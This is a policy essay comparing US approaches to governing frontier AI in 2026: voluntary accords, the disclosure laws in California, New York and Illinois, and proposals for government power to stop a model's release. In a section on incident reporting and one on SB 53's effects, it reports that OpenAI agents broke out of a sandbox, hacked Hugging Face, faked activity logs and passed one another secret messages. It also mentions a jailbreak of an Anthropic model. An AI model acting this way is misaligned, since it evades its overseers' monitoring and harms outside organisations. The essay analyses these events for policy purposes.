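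Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks, which Nolan collects in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but one person familiar with the briefing said it defined neither term clearly. A mixed group of officials reviews the models and wants them as close to launch-ready as possible, almost the opposite of what Zuckerberg proposed six days later. During the review, a model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's staff may have only limited access to it. If that is right, the framework would also restrict internal use, which many other proposals overlook.

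The framework appears not to cover open-weight models. That spares companies such as Meta a review of their open releases, but it also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials. Some smaller developers fear the exemption will hurt them, because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

The secrecy has annoyed people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook only the companies can read does not work. There may be good reasons to classify the tests, since a published test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. Those reasons don't apply to the list of participating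 companies. If the public cannot tell whether a developer submitted its model, declining will not hurt the developer's reputation, and a voluntary scheme loses its main incentive.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House and published an agreement on Truth Social. It is generally known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which reproduces much of the text, gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Zuckerberg (Meta). Microsoft, which attended the August briefing, did not sign.

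The accord is less than 400 words long, as AFP notes in *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
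- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

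Banks have long used a similar arrangement, and it is sensible. It would address part of David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI's culture by giving safety staff a route to directors who do not run the business. The wording about hacking responds directly to the summer's break-ins. But the external auditor would check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company with modest aims for its controls could pass. None of the four steps requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or to hold back a model because of them.

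Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can sue over a breach. He compared it to a constitution and said he might appoint a board of about ten people to police AI safety. He also said he would soon name an official to oversee the agreement. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, adds that he would consult the industry before choosing that official. Trump has political reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times.

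Since then, there has been little public sign of the ten-person board, the common standards or the auditors' first reports. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had previously promised them, so it will be hard to tell how much the accord has changed. The accord leaves open the possibility of legislation, with a line that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Amodei signed it but told reporters that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was still under discussion.

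### How companies have kept earlier promises

The White House commitments of 2023 are the best-studied test of voluntary commitments. By July 2024, 16 companies had made eight promises. Among other things, they promised to have insiders and outsiders probe their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

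Wang and colleagues broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the wording of the commitments. They then checked what each company had published up to the end of 2024, making 480 judgements in all. A company scored one point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places. Protection of model weights had the lowest average, 17 percent, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on it.

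These figures measure disclosure better than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could keep a promise and still score zero. Security is the clearest case, because a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its most valuable secrets. Some of the low scorers also develop few models of their own. The study is therefore weak evidence that companies broke half their promises, but strong evidence that, more than a year after most of them signed, nobody outside could tell whether they had kept their word. A high score doesn't show that the commitments worked, since OpenAI might have done the same things without signing.

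The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a more demanding set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Before Seoul only three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published such frameworks. By late 2025 the research group METR counted twelve. That is an achievement for a text no court can enforce, but about eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a framework, which was the easiest of their promises to keep. xAI had only a draft ready for Paris, missed its own May deadline for the final version and published it in August.

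Companies have also loosened or missed promises that were harder to keep:

- OpenAI said in 2023 that it would give a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team within a year, and people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything like that share.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took several weeks to publish a safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.
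- OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.
- Anthropic had promised in 2023 not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards for them. It gave up that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace. It promised more public reporting on risk instead.

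Defenders of voluntary commitments can fairly answer much of this criticism. Companies revise their frameworks because they learn more about the risks, and the reason for preferring promises to laws was that promises can be changed quickly. Companies have also shown restraint that no law required. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting. Much of what legislators now write into law, including the safety framework, began as a voluntary practice at a company.

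The reply works less well for the promises to stop. New evidence about risk might have justified a better test or a different threshold, but OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's retreat both depended on what competitors might do. A company cannot solve that problem by making a more sincere promise, because its competitors remain free to ignore it. The September accord at least calls for six companies to take the same steps at the same time, though it does not call for any of them to stop.

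## The case for mandatory disclosure

A company that has promised to publish its safety tests can stop as soon as a competitor does, but a statute can require every developer it covers to continue. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report severe incidents to the state. None of these laws specifies how to build a model or allows an official to refuse a release.

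### Why start with disclosure

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, keep a kill switch and hire outside auditors every year, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for principles instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out their principles under the motto "trust but verify". In September 2025, Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, that draws on them.

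The main reason to start with disclosure is uncertainty about AI's dangers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", which is Collingridge's problem of acting too early or too late, applied to AI. Lawmakers have to be right about the danger to prescribe a particular test, but they can require developers to publish whatever tests they ran without that knowledge, and the requirement still works when a new danger appears. Contributors to the study have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

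Publishing also places little burden on developers. The leading companies already write safety frameworks, and the state laws let developers put the required information in the model card, the technical summary that usually accompanies a release. Developers may remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

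In return, the state gets evidence for later rules. Once several developers have published their danger levels and test results, officials can compare them and require the better practices. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The institute generally favours light regulation, so its support suggests that the idea appeals well beyond the people who want strict rules.

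### One template in three states

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois used the same core template. Most definitions match almost word for word in California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

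| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
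| Report with each new model | Large developers summarise risk assessments, results and outsiders' role | Same | Same, in machine-readable form |
| Risks from internal use | Summary to the state, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
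| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff | No section | Protects safety staff |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

All three laws centre on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

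In its framework, a large developer must explain how it decides that a model has reached a danger level, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages models that only its staff use. The company chooses the content, but a court can fine it for breaking the framework or making misleading statements about the framework. The company may weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

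New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. A large developer may not develop or run a frontier model in either state without filing a statement that names its owners and a contact for officials, and it must pay a share of the cost of administering the law. This is much weaker than licensing because the state office does not judge the model. New York's office, unlike California's, can also add reporting requirements by regulation.

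New York's legislators originally wanted penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amended act lowers those maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

### A worked example: a break-in found on a Monday

Suppose that in 2027, at noon on a Monday, a developer learns that a model it was testing has entered another organisation's systems. The intrusion hurt nobody and did little damage. The three state laws require a report only for a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

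- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

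The break-in fits none of these descriptions, so no state requires a report. Different facts would change the answer:

| What the developer learns on Monday | California | New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model entered outside systems and hurt nobody | No report | No report | Saturday, if the breach is serious |
| It also deceived its developer, in the way the laws describe | Tuesday, 15 days later | Thursday noon | Saturday |
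| It disrupted a hospital and a patient suffered injury | Tuesday, 15 days later | Thursday noon | Saturday |
| The disruption could kill a patient at any moment | Tuesday noon, the next day | Tuesday noon, the next day | Saturday |

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps them show that they comply with the AI Act, have five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. This duty applies whether or not the breach causes injury or a billion dollars of damage, though a developer might argue that the code does not cover a model still in testing.

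The first row of the table is close to what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

His reading is easy to defend for the break-in itself, but less so for what the models did to OpenAI. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation, summarised by Mission Local, which found that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs and left one another secret messages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only a test designed to bring out the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test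 to measure hacking. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is a vague standard for a developer to apply within days.

### Who is free to report a danger

An incident below the threshold can still reach the authorities if an employee reports it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly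 updates to anyone who uses it, and normally share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists contractors among those who lost it. "Illusion" goes too far, because California's general whistleblower law still lets other employees report that a company has broken SB 53. But an engineer with no safety role may have no protection under either law for reporting a practice that is dangerous but legal.

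SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's launch safety reports, had the kind of job the act describes, but it would not have covered his essay in *The Atlantic*. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed contains very similar protections, but not California's rule on the burden of proof. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so staff there must rely on the state's general labour law.

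### Why the laws count computation and revenue

Each law uses computation to pick out models and revenue to pick out companies. A developer can estimate its computation in advance, so it knows beforehand which duties will apply. California's legislators included this predictability in SB 53's criteria for any future definition, along with simplicity and whether outsiders can verify the result. The revenue test spares universities and young companies the fuller paperwork. The legislators acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and left that to later legislation.

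Newsom himself had objected to this kind of threshold when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Three developments have strengthened his objection.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. The laws count the computation used in a model's original training run and in any later changes the developer makes to it. A distilled model is a new model, so the computation used to train the larger one probably does not count toward its total. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), New York's 2025 bill also covered derived models. The amended act does not mention them.

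None of the laws counts computation at run time, the work a model does when somebody uses it. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or if many copies work together, and a training threshold doesn't measure these gains. In OpenAI's case, about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board inside the company's systems, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If they halved it every year, a model as capable as one that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in three years, a quarter of the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would increase the number of ordinary models above the threshold, so the laws would cover some systems far behind the frontier and miss some dangerous ones.

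The revenue test would exclude a laboratory that raised billions from investors and trained a frontier model but sold nothing. The laboratory would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released. But it would not need a safety framework, and it would not face the penalties for failing to report, which apply only to large developers.

These flaws would be worse in a law that banned or licensed models. Under a disclosure law, a company wrongly covered by the threshold writes some unnecessary reports. Leaving out a dangerous developer is the more serious mistake, because the state may then hear nothing from it. Regular revision could limit that problem, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have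 let the attorney general change the definitions directly. Under the final law, the threshold can change only as fast as the legislature can pass a bill.

### What SB 53 has produced so far

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and outsiders can see only part of its effect. Safety frameworks are public, but most of the leading developers had published one before the law required it. For those companies, the law's main effect is that the attorney general can now sue them for breaking it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, was not convinced that this had changed much, saying at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

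The number of incident reports is not public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal where developers and members of the public file them confidentially, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce summaries with companies' names removed. The total may well be zero. Bauer-Kahan said that when the law passed, no frontier company had reached its threshold for a report.

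Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the OpenAI break-in, but no fine under SB 53 has been made public. He may have a case even if no report was due. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight, and OpenAI would be in violation if it did not follow its own framework during the test.

The public learned about the summer's incidents mostly from victims, journalists and the companies' own disclosures. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an earlier, undisclosed incident in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not cover that incident either, or the ones Anthropic and Meta disclosed.

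This is a poor first result for a law meant to inform the government about emerging dangers. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident, but nobody can test that claim, and he was running for Congress when he made it. OpenAI's position is better evidence that SB 53 requires too little, because the company opposed SB 1047 but has called for a stronger SB 53 since the break-in.

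### Whether disclosure makes anyone safer

Supporters of stricter rules object that a developer could publish an accurate report that its new model is dangerous and still release it the same day. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Only Illinois will require independent audits.

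The penalties are also weak. A $1 million fine is less than a millionth of the valuation at which Anthropic went public, although the company could lose much more in business if it were found to have misled the public. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. New York's requirement that developers describe their practices "in detail" may help prevent that.

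Defenders can reply that a statute matters most for companies that would otherwise publish nothing. Some signatories of the Seoul commitments never produced the framework they promised, and a legal duty should apply to any of them that cross the thresholds. Disclosure can also make it more embarrassing to weaken a safeguard, since the company must explain its reasons publicly. Both effects could influence an undecided developer, though they would not stop a determined one.

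Opponents of regulation make the opposite complaint, that disclosure burdens companies without protecting anyone. Eight of California's members of Congress called the risks behind SB 1047 "hypothetical" in 2024, which is harder to argue after the summer of 2026. The burden also looks small, because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue face the full duties, and each state can let a developer meet its reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. Preparing three sets of filings with different deadlines is a nuisance, but probably not a serious cost for a company of that size.

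The claim that SB 53 makes nobody safer is more persuasive. The law asks mostly for documents that the leading companies had already written and for reports of disasters that have not happened yet, which is also why the burden is light. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who support the law, include better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to work on. A modest change would require a report whenever a developer's model gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems. Under that rule, the state would have learned of the July break-in, and the developer would have had to write only a few pages. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company, and a rule that broad would overwhelm its staff with reports of stolen passwords and phishing emails. But the state could exclude those and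 still require developers to report break-ins by their own models.

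## The case for government power to stop a release

Disclosure laws alone do not stop a developer from releasing a model it has reported to be dangerous. Drug companies, by contrast, must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the medicine stays off the market. Supporters of a government power to stop releases want a similar check on frontier AI.

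Amodei used to think such a rule was premature. He changed his mind because Mythos Preview convinced him that frontier models can threaten banks, infrastructure and national security, and because these risks are now specific enough to test for. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) drew a similar conclusion from the summer's break-ins. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and allies such as Consumer Reports told Senate leaders that the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.

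The case is strongest for irreversible harm, such as a pandemic, that falls on people who never chose to use the product. It is weaker for faults that a developer can correct by withdrawing the model.

### What Anthropic proposed in June

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which accompanied Amodei's essay, sets out a detailed plan. The rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. The spending test would also cover a rich laboratory that sells nothing, which the state laws mostly don't cover.

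The developer would test its models for the four risks in Amodei's essay: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would publish its results with each materially more capable model and a report every six months on the overall risk from its models, including any much riskier ones that only its staff use.

Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the uncensored risk report, examine the company's most capable models, question its staff and publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company's conclusions. Anthropic worries that companies would shop around for lenient evaluators, so it suggests that the government rate them and assign the best ones at random in important cases. It also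 concedes that there is no mature supply of evaluators yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of OpenAI's rival plan, noting that most of what the plan needs to work "has yet to be built".

A government agency could act against a developer in four situations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
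- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that a model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards working.

The agency could then fine the developer or forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could make the developer restrict a model already in use. Penalties for skipping evaluations or reports would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue.

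Several limits are meant to prevent favouritism. The agency could act only on the four grounds above, not on its own opinion of a model's risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and a developer could challenge any penalty through a fast court review. Legislators who wanted a stronger limit could require the agency to sue for every remedy. Even then, the agency might impose a provisional order in an emergency, but the order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

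The framework falls short of aircraft certification, despite the comparisons with aviation. It sets no waiting period and does not require the evaluator's approval before release, and its remedies mostly apply after deployment. A developer could therefore launch unless somebody intervened, whereas an aircraft manufacturer cannot deliver an aircraft without a certificate.

### How Washington stopped Anthropic's own models

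Later that month the government stopped two of Anthropic's models without any such statute. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that a letter received on 12 June ordered the company to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Fable 5 was on general release, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was available to a smaller group.

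Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

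The letter came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export something. The bureau cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by specified foreign users. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called that choice odd. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

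In a letter of 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published, members of Congress asked the department for the factual basis and asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

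Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. It said that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The jailbreak came from a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said the company had lost the government's trust as a result (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*).

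Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists two other explanations that circulated in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Anthropic had reportedly shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and it had been fighting the Pentagon over the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation mattered most. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific reasons, and a government that doesn't give specific reasons will struggle to show that its motive was safety.

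The ban lasted 18 days. Mythos 5 first became available again to a select group of government-approved organisations (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). The department then dropped the licence requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic also began sending some cybersecurity questions to a less capable model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of joint work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

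The government also pressured OpenAI, asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), but did not issue an order as it did to Anthropic.

Anthropic concluded that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It added that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release anything. Kessler's testimony, by contrast, implies that existing powers were enough and that the department had used them properly. Froman thinks the government settled who decides by showing that it would, but was left relying on "ad hoc legal contortions".

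His reading seems the most useful for anyone designing a law. The U.S. government can already take a model away from hundreds of millions of users in one evening. Part of the reason to want a statute is that it would probably slow that process down.

### Anthropic's narrower draft

By October Anthropic was circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order to block a model, and that no other agency or official could suspend one.

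The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) cites Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who complains that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that provides for corrective orders and sets standards for evaluators.

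Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that a capricious government has targeted and that now wants protection. That is a fair explanation and, after June, a partial defence. It is reasonable to make officials prove their case to a judge, but much harder to justify asking the judge to consider the consequences of only one kind of mistake. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the bill's language on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

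### Four other designs

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill of their own. In September, before any text was public, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters account of its terms. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models.

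*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the bill might be introduced within a week. An undated Newsquawk (2026) headline, citing Punchbowl News, later said that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. The headline rests on unnamed sources and does not show which side was asking for more.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Stopping a model would therefore be an exception, and companies would release most models without government approval.

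*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares plans that two of the companies have proposed. Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, the developer itself would certify the model to FARO, and officials would have no discretionary power to block the release. Audit firms would review the developer each year, at first mainly to check whether it had followed its own stated process.

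Microsoft's 2023 plan is the strictest of the group. A new regulator would license powerful models before deployment, as well as the data centres that train them. Developers would give advance notice of large training runs, and operators of critical infrastructure would have "safety brakes" to disconnect an AI system that misbehaved. OpenAI wants CAISI to become the government's central testing body but has not said whether CAISI should be able to halt a release.

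### One model under six plans

A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in annual AI revenue plans to launch a model in thirty days. Its tests suggest that the model could help a novice with parts of making a pathogen, although safeguards block most such requests.

Under Microsoft's plan, the developer would notify the government before training the model and need a licence before releasing it. If the regulator was unsure about the safeguards, the release would be delayed. Under Google's plan, the developer would certify the model and could release it on schedule. An auditor might later find that the developer had fully followed its own procedures.

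Anthropic's June framework would require the developer to publish its test results at launch. If an evaluator had found a significant risk that the safeguards did not remove, the agency could fine the developer or, in an extreme case, restrict the model. The October draft would require more of officials. If the evaluator decides ten days before launch that the danger is imminent, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. That leaves the department a week to prepare its own case and persuade a judge. If the judge needs longer, the launch can apparently go ahead.

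Under the Senate draft, the government would block the model and the developer, rather than the government, would have to sue, so the model would presumably stay off the market during the case. Under the SAFE AI Act, the two sides would argue over whether the danger was "immediate". A model whose safeguards mostly work might be seriously dangerous but not immediately so, and officials might have to wait for signs of misuse before acting.

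| Plan | Who tests | Who decides | Standard for stopping the model | Time | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Developer, then independent evaluator | Agency, or a court if legislators prefer | Significant catastrophic risk despite safeguards, or a missing or defective evaluation | No fixed wait | Fast court review |
| Anthropic, October | Evaluator, which the developer may pay | Federal court, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold | 72 hours to report the risk, then the court's timetable | A court decides from the start |
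| Senate draft | In dispute | Government | Unsafe; details open | – | Federal court |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Outside reviewers | Government, in an emergency | "Serious and immediate danger" | – | "Due process", unspecified |
| Google's FARO | Developer; yearly outside audit | Developer, by certifying | No discretionary block | – | – |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Outside testers, as part of licensing | New regulator | Failure to obtain a licence | Until the licence arrives | – |

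A dash means that Stan, the bill's sponsors or Pielemeier and colleagues give no detail.

These plans differ most in what happens when officials are undecided, short of staff or late. Only Microsoft's plan keeps the model off the market in those cases, as the FDA does with a drug. It is also probably the hardest to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most pro-regulatory state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

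### Abuse, delay and advantage to large companies

The June ban made the fear of arbitrary or political use a practical objection. Supporters of a statute can reply that the government already has the power, and that a law would at least oblige it to state its grounds and defend them in court. This reply works only if the new law replaces the use of export controls for this purpose. Otherwise, an administration that expects to lose in court can send another letter instead. Anthropic's October draft addresses this by forbidding other agencies to suspend a model, but then nobody could act if the Commerce Department were slow or unwilling. ARI insists that the government must always keep the authority to act when private evaluators fail.

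Anthropic's earlier idea of a provisional order looks like the best compromise. Officials could stop a dangerous model within hours, but would have to justify the decision to a judge within a fixed number of days. In June, that would have forced the Commerce Department to produce its evidence about the jailbreak while the ban was still in force.

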